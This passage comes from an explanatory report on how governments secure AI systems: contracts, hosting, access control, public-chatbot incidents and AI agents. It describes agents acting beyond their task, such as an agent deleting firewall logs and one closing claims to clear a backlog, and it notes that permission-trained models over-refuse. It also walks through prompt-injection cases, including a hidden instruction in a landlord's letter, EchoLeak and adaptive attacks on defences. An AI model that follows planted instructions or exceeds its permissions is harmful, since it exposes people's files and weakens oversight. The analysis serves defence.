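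An agency also has to check whether the data centre itself is certified. NEXTDC's *Expanding Australia's Sovereign Digital Foundations* (2025) announced Strategic status under the Hosting Certification Framework for data centres in Adelaide and Darwin, while four of the company's other sites, including one in Sydney, remained outside the framework. A separate scheme, the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), covers technical controls. Assessors endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate check a cloud service against the Information Security Manual, which calls for a new assessment at least every 24 months.

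The hosting framework applies only to data centre and cloud providers, so it doesn't cover a company that develops a model and runs it on someone else's servers. In October 2025, Home Affairs partly filled this gap with an advisory on generative AI. Agencies could use the technology with OFFICIAL information, the marking for routine government business, if the product came from a certified host or from a company that had passed a check for foreign ownership, control or influence, as OpenAI and Anthropic had. iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data* reported that agencies could use about 18 suppliers without further vetting. At the time, the department was talking to suppliers about rules for PROTECTED information.

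### What an AI contract can require

Certification applies to every customer, so an agency needs a contract to set its own conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest limits on training with the agency's data, separate cloud residencies, audit rights, continuity requirements and a shared responsibility model. In the United States, GSA's contract clause for large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA adopted it as a deviation from its usual regulations, so contracting officers can use it before formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

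The June draft prohibited training models on government data, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). When a contract ends, the final clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent documents so that a retrieval program can search them.) The list must include the weights because they can retain parts of the old benefits letters. The agency receives written documentation of the deletion but has no practical way to search the contractor's backups.

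PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* reports that the June draft required written consent before a contractor moved government data away from agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) says the final clause lets cloud hosts, technical support and maintenance firms have access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This limit on access is needed because data can stay in one country while an engineer in another works on the system that holds it. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, with American "digital escorts" entering their commands. Some escorts lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for that work within days of the report.

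The GSA clause adapts audit rights to AI. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) rightly argues that testing a separate demonstration model would not show how the real service behaves. For AI agents, the contractor must also supply a summary of recorded actions, the sources the system retrieved and any access by human reviewers, but only where the system records them. The June draft expressly exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, so these rights let an agency measure a model's behaviour but not inspect the model itself.

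It is harder to decide who may have the logs. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) points out that a contractor's confidential instructions and the government's files enter the model together, and that detailed logs can capture the contractor's methods step by step. The logs can also expose the government. For example, a sudden rise in queries about one employer might reveal a fraud investigation, even if nobody saw the queries. GSA's final text excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the definition of a model's outputs. It adds a category, "government usage context", for records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. An agency should decide which logs fall into each category before the contractor starts keeping them.

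The GSA clause is most specific about continuity, but also most hedged there. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to both the old and new versions for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor must tell the agency about the retirement within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Such retirements are routine. Zava cites a Claude model for which Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before its retirement on 30 November 2026. Thirty days would be enough for the benefits agency to run its 300 test letters through the new model, if it had kept the letters.

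The contractor must also report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less accurate. The report is due within seven days of the contractor identifying the change, so an office that sends 5,000 letters a week could send that many from the altered model before hearing about it. The government may suspend use of the model at any time. Suspension protects claimants from a faulty assistant, but the office then needs another way to write their letters.

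GSA changed its mind about shared responsibility. Its June draft defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and passed duties down to companies that might have no direct contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The final clause applies to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this in its comments, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor remains responsible for all the work, must make best efforts to vet its subcontractors and has 72 hours to report a material violation. The new rule is simpler, but a developer that trains a model, delivers the weights and never touches the agency's data probably has no obligations under it, even though it had the best opportunity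 to insert a backdoor.

BSA, a software industry association, had asked GSA to align the clause with FedRAMP and Level 5 authorisations so that companies would not face the same requirement twice. The request is reasonable for encryption and access controls, but less so for model replacement, deletion of fine-tuned weights and tests of the model's answers, because a cloud assessment doesn't cover them.

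### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025, an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset. Few of the victims had ever dealt with Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used to record how people navigated the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. Mixpanel detected the intrusion around 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told its customers soon afterwards.

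The dataset contained account holders' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, and organisation or user identification numbers. OpenAI said the attacker had not obtained prompts, answers, passwords, access keys or payment details. It also stopped using Mixpanel. The main danger was therefore that an attacker who knew which officials managed an agency's AI account, and that account's identification number, could send them a convincing fake email asking them to log in again.

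The GSA clause might not have applied to a firm like Mixpanel. According to Alston & Bird, the June draft defined government data as what the government submits to the model and what the model generates for it. A list of account holders doesn't fit that definition. Such a list might count as government usage context under the final text, but the duties passed down to subcontractors still depend on whether they handle government data. The benefits agency could close this gap by asking its contractor to name every company that receives account or usage data, and by registering shared work addresses instead of officials' names.

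### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is designed to prevent the host's staff from reading the agency's data, even if they ignore a contract that forbids it. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Other software on the machine, including the host's own operating system, can read only the encrypted data.

Before the agency sends anything, it needs proof that it is connected to a real protected area. When the area starts up, the chip performs remote attestation: it calculates a hash of the software inside and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The agency's program checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one and only then sends the key that unlocks the case files. Large language models also need graphics processors, and Nvidia has sold processors with a similar protected mode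 since its H100.

Researchers have found two kinds of attack that get around this protection. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out secrets from things like timing or the pattern of memory use, without reading the memory directly. A physical attack requires someone to handle the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published a physical attack called TEE.fail. They put a home-made device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same place in memory always produced the same encrypted text, and the researchers used such patterns to recover secret keys, including attestation keys. An attacker who has the attestation keys can make an unprotected machine pass the agency's check. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that these protections are not meant to stop physical attacks.

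That answer is reasonable for a manufacturer but less reassuring for a customer, because the host's technicians can open the machine. Confidential computing protects well against a curious administrator working remotely, or an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system. It protects much less well against a host that sets out to cheat, or one that a foreign government has ordered to cooperate. Agencies should therefore still care who owns the building. Encrypted memory also doesn't protect prompts that the software inside the protected area writes to an ordinary log.

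### A few vendors or the agency's own machines

Agencies accept these limits largely because renting is cheap and quick. Suppose each of the benefits agency's 5,000 weekly letters takes 4,000 tokens of reading and writing, and the supplier charges $5 per million tokens. The agency would pay $100 a week. A server able to run a large model might cost $300,000, or about $1,440 a week over four years, excluding electricity and staff. On these invented figures, the agency would need over 14 times as much work before buying the server cost less than renting. It would also need a second server in case the first broke down.

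Prices can change once an agency has come to rely on a service. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that OpenAI was moving from a flat fee to charges based on usage, just as other companies' government deals were about to expire. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic agreed in October to a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase. Even with large discounts, usage pricing shifts the risk of heavy demand to the agency. An agency that has rebuilt its work around one assistant will probably pay more rather than go back to doing that work by hand.

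Using two suppliers is a partial remedy, because both may run on the same cloud, and instructions that produce good letters with one model may work less well with the other. The agency can make switching easier if it keeps its own copies of the instructions, the retrieval collection and the test letters, and tests the second model on those letters every few months. It could also keep a smaller open-weight model on a modest machine for the weeks when the main service is down, though the drafts would be poorer and caseworkers would have more to correct.

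For benefits letters, an approved cloud with a fixed model version and a tested fallback is probably the better choice, since a caseworker can still write a letter if the service fails. The case for isolated machines is much stronger where a leak could expose an informant, or where soldiers would depend on the system during an operation. But although a small agency would control its own server, a single overworked administrator could easily run it less securely than a large cloud company would, and might fall months behind on security updates.

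## Which staff may use an AI system, and with what data?

Wherever the benefits agency runs its assistant, it has to decide who may ask it questions, who may change it, and which files it may read on each person's behalf. Agencies have long made these decisions for databases and shared folders, and the same rules apply to AI. But an assistant can search thousands of files in seconds, so a permission set carelessly years ago can suddenly do a lot of damage.

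### Users, administrators and developers

Caseworkers are ordinary users, and administrators hold the privileged accounts that control permissions, servers and logs. A developer is anyone who can alter the training data, the weights or the system instructions, which are the fixed text supplied to the model before every request.

A dishonest caseworker can misuse the files in their own queue, while a dishonest administrator can open other people's files and may be able to erase the evidence. A developer could change every letter the agency sends by adding one sentence to the system instructions, even without ever opening a claim.

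The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is the benefits agency's real counterpart in Britain. DWP's *Privileged Users Security policy*, updated in June 2026, covers identities that can modify AI training data, model weights or "inference pipelines", the software that passes requests to a model and returns its answers. The policy doesn't name system instructions. They are arguably part of the pipeline, but an agency that borrowed the policy would do better to list them.

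DWP ranks privileged access by the damage a compromise would do, whatever the person's job title. Tier 0 accounts control identities across the organisation, while Tier 3 accounts are for limited jobs such as resetting passwords. For work in Tiers 0 and 1, administrators must use locked-down computers, separate from the ones they use for email and browsing. DWP doesn't assign AI developers to a tier, but by its test, someone who can replace the letter-writing model probably belongs in Tier 1, which covers critical data and applications.

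### Granting and removing access

Most organisations start with role-based permissions, which they attach to a job, such as "caseworker", and give to everyone who does it. Reviewing 30 roles is much easier than reviewing 3,000 individual lists of permissions, but roles are often too broad. Caseworkers in the benefits agency all have the same role but handle different claims, so least privilege also needs a rule that checks whether a claim is in the caseworker's queue that day.

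Permissions also depend on knowing who is asking. DWP requires multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, so users must give a password and a second proof of identity that is separate from the device they are working on. If someone asks by phone or video for a critical change, staff must confirm the request through another channel, because AI can fake a voice or a face. Administrators may share an account only if a senior official accepts the risk, because the account's log can't show which person did what.

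DWP wants privileged access to end when the task does. It also requires access to be removed when someone changes jobs or leaves, automatically if possible, and applies the same rule to accounts used by software. Each contractor with privileged access must answer to a permanent member of staff who reviews that access. People who change jobs are probably easier to overlook than people who leave. A caseworker who moves to the appeals team still works in the building and may keep the old permissions for years. They may also keep their saved conversations with the assistant, which can contain extracts from files they are no longer allowed to open.

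A log should let security staff detect misuse that these controls miss. For an AI assistant, it should record the person, the question and every file used to produce the answer. If it records only the retrieval program's account, all the activity will appear to come from one user, which makes insiders harder to catch. Security staff could once set an alert for someone opening hundreds of files to collect claimants' addresses to sell, but that alert might miss someone who gets the same addresses by asking an assistant one question.

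*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), includes a worked example of a department that logs each user's identity, the time, the prompt, the answer and references to any uploaded files. The department's security team reviews the log every month. Such a log holds copies of sensitive text, so the agency must also restrict who can read it.

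### Three staff and three sets of files

Suppose the benefits agency keeps claim files, medical reports and fraud investigation files. A caseworker and a fraud investigator use the assistant, and an engineer maintains its retrieval program and system instructions. Under least privilege, their access might look like this.

| | Claim files | Medical reports | Fraud files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The 40 claims in their queue | Reports attached to those claims | None |
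| Fraud investigator | Claims under investigation by them | Only with a manager's approval | Their own cases |
| Engineer | None; works with invented claims | None | None |

Now suppose that the retrieval program can open everything and doesn't check who is asking. The caseworker asks why a payment is late. The program finds a note by the investigator, and the model drafts a letter explaining that the agency has paused the payment because it suspects undeclared income. The caseworker has now learned about a secret investigation by asking a reasonable question, and the claimant will learn about it too if the caseworker sends the letter without reading it carefully.

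Checking the caseworker's permissions would fix this only if the permissions are right. An investigator might have saved some case notes in 2019 in a folder that all staff could open, and nobody noticed because nobody else knew the folder existed. An assistant that searches by meaning could find the notes as soon as it is connected, without violating any permissions. Before connecting the assistant, the agency should therefore look for folders that are open to everyone and leave out any folder it hasn't checked.

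Keeping more data out of an AI system is safer still. In another of NCSC-IE's examples, a department builds one assistant for the public and one for caseworkers, and keeps live case files and personal data out of both. This works for an assistant that explains policy, but the benefits agency's assistant can't write the letter without the claimant's file.

Permissions are harder to enforce on data used for training. If the developer fine-tunes the model on letters from all three sets of files, the weights may retain some of that information, with no labels showing which file it came from. A permission check at retrieval can't remove it. The only safe rule is to let people query the model only if they are allowed to see every document used to train it, and nobody in the table above is. The agency could remove personal details from the letters before training, or train a separate model for investigators.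 It could also leave the restricted files out of training and supply them through retrieval, where it can still check permissions.

The same difficulty arises with classified information. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to have AI companies train models on classified data. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance is allowed to see only the secrets their work requires, so a clearance alone would not be enough to justify access to a model trained on data from many programmes.

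Some disclosures don't involve any restricted file. Suppose the caseworker may read both the claim files, which show which staff opened them recently, and the staff directory, which lists the members of the fraud team. If they ask the assistant which of their 40 claims the fraud team opened last week, the answer is a list of suspects. A patient caseworker could work this out by hand, but the assistant makes it easy enough to happen by accident. Checking permissions for each document separately won't prevent this, because the caseworker is allowed to read them all. The agency has to consider in advance what combinations of data could reveal and, in this case, deny the assistant access to the record of who opened each file.

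### Filtering the documents or instructing the model

The agency can keep fraud files out of a caseworker's answers in two ways. It can program the retrieval software to exclude the files, so that the model never receives them. Or it can give the model all the files and add an instruction such as "do not reveal fraud investigations to caseworkers". The instruction is quick to write and may work perfectly in a demonstration.

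Instructing a model to withhold a restricted file only makes disclosure less likely. The model still has the text, and a user can ask for it as a summary, a translation or a timeline. If the model withheld the file 99.5% of the time and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 200 different wordings would have about a 63% chance of getting it at least once. A program that checks the user's login against a list of permissions gives the same result on every attempt.

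Training a model to respect permissions helps, but it is not enough. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compares written instructions, a separate verification step and fine-tuning in models that turn questions into database queries. Verification made refusals more precise, and fine-tuning helped the models reason about permissions without an outside check. But the models that were less likely to give people data outside their role often refused legitimate requests. The tests covered databases rather than letters and case notes, where permissions are usually less explicit. *Permit* (2026) adds that this kind of training usually gives a model one fairly uniform policy. That suits requests the model should refuse from anyone, but works poorly when the right answer depends on who is asking.

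A system can filter data at several points before the model reads any of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three designs, using the example of an officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472.

- Metadata filtering stores each passage with a label showing who may read it, and searches only the passages the user may see. It becomes awkward when permissions change, because the labels on every affected passage must change too.
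- Namespace separation puts restricted files in a store of their own, which other users' searches can't reach. This is strong protection for the most sensitive files, but it means keeping duplicates of anything that belongs in more than one store.
- Post-retrieval filtering searches everything, then drops what the user may not see before passing the rest to the model. It is the easiest to build and "insufficient alone", because a single failure in the filter lets the restricted text through.

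The benefits agency could use all three. It could put fraud files in a separate store, label the claims and medical reports, and check the passages against the live records system just before the model reads them. When a claim is reassigned and the labels are updated only overnight, this check stops the previous caseworker from reading it for the rest of the day.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, likewise finds late checks "far riskier" than early ones. It also warns that leaks return when software has to infer permissions from ordinary language or when labels are imperfect. A fraud note labeled as an ordinary claim would pass all three of the agency's checks.

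Software faults can also defeat a filter. In January 2026, customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's email and files, found it summarising emails labelled confidential, despite a policy they had set to prevent this. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the problem to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reports that Britain's National Health Service flagged the fault internally.

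According to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, the fault was less serious than showing people their colleagues' mail, but it still broke customers' rule that the assistant should not process those emails at all. An agency should therefore test its filters regularly, for instance by planting an invented fraud file and asking the assistant for it from a caseworker's account. Engineers can find and fix errors in a filter's code, but they can't guarantee that a model will always follow an instruction.

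Even a filter that works perfectly leaves other problems. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that prompt injection can come from a document the user is allowed to read. The planted instructions can't extract a fraud file the model never received, but they could distort the letter, or cause greater harm if the assistant can also take actions. A refusal may also reveal information. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers defences against users who try to infer which documents a collection contains. If the assistant answered "you may not see that investigation" for some claimants and "no investigation found" for others, it would reveal who was under investigation. It should give the same reply in both cases.

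Instructions to the model are useful when staff are allowed to read information that shouldn't appear in what they send out. For example, the filter will let a claimant's medical report through because the caseworker is allowed to read it, but a letter to the claimant's landlord shouldn't mention it. The agency can tell the model to leave medical details out of such letters and rely on the caseworker to catch mistakes.

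### Which information may go into which tool

These permissions protect files inside the agency's own system. Staff can still copy text from a file into a different tool, so governments have written rules about which information staff may enter into which tools.

Australia's main rule is Policy Advisory 001-2025, the October 2025 advisory on OFFICIAL information (Department of Home Affairs, *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF*, 2025). The department's *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that federal bodies must choose an approved provider, cover classified information in staff training, and put each tool through their usual authorisation process. On 13 October, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) announced matching guidance on public tools such as ChatGPT. *Not sensitive?*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, describes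 this as a shift from caution to controlled access.

The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* forbids staff to put information marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above into a public tool. It also forbids entering personal information, whatever the document's marking. Staff should assume that anything they enter could become public.

The Department of Finance lets its staff use more sensitive data with an internal tool. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes internal guidance from March and April 2026 that bases the choice of tool on the data's classification. Staff with a full Copilot licence who have registered the use may use sensitive and protected information in "work mode", which runs inside the department's own environment, but not in "web mode". The department confirms that its internal Copilot may handle information up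 to PROTECTED.

The US Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) makes the same distinction, allowing sensitive data only in tools inside an approved "trust boundary". Staff have to check the data's markings or ask someone to find out how sensitive it is. The rule is sensible, but an agency shouldn't rely on busy staff to notice a small switch on the screen. It could turn web mode off for anyone who handles case files.

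DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, relies more on approval of each use. Staff need permission from a governance board before they use an AI tool with personal data, unpublished DWP code, or information marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. They need new approval for a significant change, such as using personal data with a tool for the first time. DWP may block online tools at first, but staff with a business need can ask to have one unblocked. They may not try to use DeepSeek. Suppliers who use AI for DWP's work also need its explicit approval before they enter the same kinds of data.

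In the US, whether staff may enter sensitive information into an AI system depends on what the system is connected to. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026) issued a notice on 30 March about classified information and controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Staff may not enter either kind into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled", connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to environments without the necessary protection.

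Read literally, the ban in ISOO's notice would exclude many commercial cloud services, even ones the government has assessed. Interior's policy, issued less than six weeks earlier, allows controlled unclassified information in approved tools and treats enterprise services as generally meeting the standard. ISOO's notice also describes "asymmetric" systems, which it says are common in regulated settings. These take in outside information but don't pass on what users enter. The notice doesn't explain how such a system could draw on the public web without being internet-enabled. Agencies will probably read the ban as applying only to systems without proper accreditation, but the wording gives a cautious security officer good grounds to refuse many accredited systems too.

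### Government data in public chatbots

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet came from a housing programme in the Northern Rivers region and had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the breach affected 2,031 people. The data included names, addresses, dates of birth and some sensitive health information, but no passport, driver's licence or tax file numbers.

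The NSW Reconstruction Authority had not approved the tool. Its first public statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, called the person a former contractor, while the later account says former temporary staff member. GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025) dates the announcement to the long weekend before 7 October, more than six months after the upload. The authority has found no evidence that the data is publicly available or that a third party has accessed it. That is somewhat reassuring, but for half a year the people concerned didn't know about the upload and so couldn't watch for misuse of their data.

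Someone working at the authority sent a large file of personal data to an outside company; no attacker got into its systems. An independent review recommended clearer decision-making, stronger policies and more regular checks of data security controls. The authority has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from core systems. The download limit is probably more useful, because it also makes it harder to leak the file by email or on a memory stick. If the benefits agency's caseworkers never need 12,000 rows at once, its system shouldn't let them export that many.

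The second case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (2026) cites four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, who said he had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only". DHS blocked ChatGPT for other employees at the time, and three of the officials said Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use it.

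CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission and described his use as "short-term and limited", with DHS controls in place. Its statement left unclear what he had uploaded. CISA dated his last use to mid-July, but the officials told Politico that security sensors had flagged uploads in August. Two of them said senior DHS officials had reviewed whether the uploads did any harm, but Politico could not establish the outcome. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February asking for the uploaded documents, the records behind the permission and the review's findings.

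The account of the uploads therefore rests on anonymous sources and a partial confirmation. If it is right, the automatic alerts worked, but they came after the documents had been uploaded. The weak point was the exception that let a senior official past the block. An agency that grants such an exception could still stop the official's account from uploading marked documents, and give the exception an end date.

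In both cases OpenAI received a copy of the data. Politico warned that material entered into the public version could help answer other users' prompts, but neither case includes evidence that this happened. The loss of control is still serious, because the agency can't verify what OpenAI keeps or who there can read it.

### Do bans drive use underground?

Many people who favour access to public chatbots argue that bans lead staff to use them secretly. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* states that restrictive policies "drive significant shadow usage", but cites no survey or monitoring data. It recommends allowing access where appropriate, with tools that block uploads and warn users.

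The claim is plausible, because a caseworker with a backlog and a phone has both a motive and a means to use an unapproved chatbot. But a survey showing that many staff use unapproved chatbots wouldn't show that bans are the cause, since staff with no ban might use public tools just as much and have no reason to hide it. A better study would compare similar offices with and without a ban, or measure use before and after one. It would also count how often staff entered restricted data, as well as how often they used a chatbot.

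The two incidents don't settle the matter either, since neither account shows a member of staff secretly turning to a chatbot because of a ban. In New South Wales the tool was unauthorised, but the authority said it introduced its block on uploads later, so the case mainly shows how little an unenforced rule does. At CISA, the person who reportedly made the uploads had permission to bypass the block.

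An agency has good reason to provide an approved internal tool whether or not the claim about bans is true, because it can log what staff enter, restrict the files they upload and agree terms with the supplier. Politico reported that DHS now has a chatbot, DHSChat, configured to keep prompts and documents within federal networks. A caseworker who made a mistake with a tool like that would cause a much smaller problem than the worker in New South Wales did.

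NCSC-IE proposes a way to find out whether an approved tool also reduces secret use. In its example, a department gives its roughly 500 staff a browser-based assistant after mandatory training, partly to draw them away from unapproved services. The security team checks every month whether staff are switching to the approved assistant or using it alongside the others. It also checks that an update hasn't turned on model training with the department's data. These checks would miss a caseworker who photographs the screen with a personal phone, but they would give the department its own figures on whether staff are switching, so it wouldn't have to assume that they are.

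An approved tool will draw staff away from public chatbots only if it does the work they need. NCSC-IE's example assistant is not allowed to receive case files or personal data, so a caseworker who wanted help with a claimant's letter would still be tempted to paste it into a public chatbot. The benefits agency is more likely to prevent this if its assistant can use the claimant's file under the caseworker's own permissions. It can then block uploads to public chatbots without leaving staff to write every letter unaided.

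## What may an AI agent reach on a person's behalf?

So far, the benefits agency's assistant only drafts letters, and a caseworker decides what happens next. The agency could save more time with an AI agent that opens the claim, updates the claimant's address, schedules the payment and sends the letter itself. The agent would need permission to change records, and the quickest way to grant it is to let the agent use the caseworker's login.

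With a caseworker's login, the agent can do everything the caseworker can, in seconds, including things nobody asked for. It also reads letters from strangers and may follow instructions in them. A caseworker would probably ignore a letter that asked for other people's files, and the agency set the caseworker's permissions assuming that kind of judgment.

### An instruction hidden in a landlord's letter

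Suppose a claimant uploads a landlord's letter as proof of rent. The letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI system that processes it to attach other claimants' files to the reply. The caseworker, who can't see the instruction, asks the agent to check the rent and write to the claimant. The agent's software gives the model the text of the letter along with the caseworker's request, and the model may treat the hidden instruction as part of the job. If it does, the records system receives a request, made with a valid login, for files that the caseworker is allowed to open.

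The person who wrote that line could not have opened any claims themselves. Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack, because someone with little access misuses a program that has a lot. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into anything. The retrieval filters would limit the agent to the 40 claims in the caseworker's queue, but they wouldn't protect those claims from this attack.

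FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a think tank's comment to the US government, cites the UK National Cyber Security Centre's view that prompt injection may be impossible to remove completely.

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant that governments also use. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data, even if the employee had never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

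### How often prompt injection succeeds

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, to test an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the strongest one that testers developed for the study worked 81% of the time. In another test, giving the attacker 25 tries raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

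Defences lower these rates. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 23.6% of tests without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November the rate for a newer model was about 1%, though in a different test, and Anthropic still called this a meaningful risk. If that rate applied to the benefits agency and 100 people a year planted instructions in their documents, about one of them would succeed.

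Published results can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence, as a real attacker could, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

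These figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, so the rate may differ for a model an agency would buy today, but they are still a good reason to plan for some attacks succeeding. A better model makes successful attacks rarer, and tighter permissions reduce what an attacker gets from one.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The main government advice on this problem is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It comes from six cyber security bodies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They sort the risks into five groups, which this section illustrates with invented cases from the benefits agency.

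| Risk | Meaning | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An agent that drafts letters can also change bank details |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for instance because software checks permissions only at start-up | A caseworker loses access to a claim at noon, but the agent can open it until it restarts |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker misdirects it | An agent told to clear the backlog closes every claim with a missing document |
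| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent misreads an income figure, and another uses it to set a payment |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | The log shows a changed payment but not who asked for it |

In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work. In another scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider's do not.

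The six bodies' most restrictive advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian edition from July, has the same sentence. Read literally, it would keep agents away from the benefits agency's case files, which are full of medical evidence. But the guidance also notes that agents already work in defence and critical infrastructure, and it includes controls for high-stakes actions. The sensible reading is that an agency should start with harmless tasks, such as sorting general enquiries, and needs a strong justification for going further.

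The guidance also tells organisations to consider alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process. For example, if the benefits agency sends a routine letter that nobody needs, it should stop sending the letter rather than automate it.

### A separate identity for each agent

People already often share their own logins with AI agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent did something. It also means the benefits agency couldn't cancel a faulty agent's login without locking out the caseworker who shares it.

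The six bodies recommend that each agent have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys. The agency keeps a registry of approved agents, refuses access to any agent that isn't on it, and regularly compares the registry with the agents that are running. The comparison should expose an agent that somebody set up for a trial and forgot.

The agent must also prove whom it is working for. It can do this with a token, a digital pass that says what its holder may do. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing such passes, already lets people allow an app to read their calendar without giving it their password. A token for the benefits agency's agent could name both the agent and the caseworker, and the records system could then allow only what three sets of permissions have in common:

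- the caseworker may read and change the 40 claims in their queue, and send letters about them;
- the agent may read claims and save drafts for any caseworker, but may never change bank details;
- the task is to draft one letter about one claim.

The overlap lets the agent read one claim and save one draft. If the agent follows the hidden line in the landlord's letter and tries to fetch other files, the records system blocks the request. The hidden line could still lead the agent to distort the draft or add medical details from the same claim, so the caseworker has to read the draft before sending it.

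Narrow permissions can fail if the agent remembers too much. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that a series of authorised steps can have a combined result that nobody approved. An agent that handled all 40 claims and kept its notes would end the day with information from 40 files, and the last letter could contain an instruction to disclose all of it. The agency can prevent this by clearing the agent's memory after each claim.

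### Credentials that expire

Developers often get an agent working by giving it a permanent key to each service it uses. NIST warns that such a key doesn't prove who is using it and usually gives broad access. It also warns that people leave keys in settings files and logs where others can find them. For example, the forgotten LiteLLM key still worked five months after the company noticed the leak.

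The alternative is to issue access when a task starts and withdraw it when the task ends, which specialists call just-in-time access. An agent with no access between tasks has what Kurtz and Krawiecka call zero standing privilege. The benefits agency might issue a token that works for ten minutes, for one claim, and only on the records system. It could also make the agent prove it holds a matching private key each time it uses the token, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

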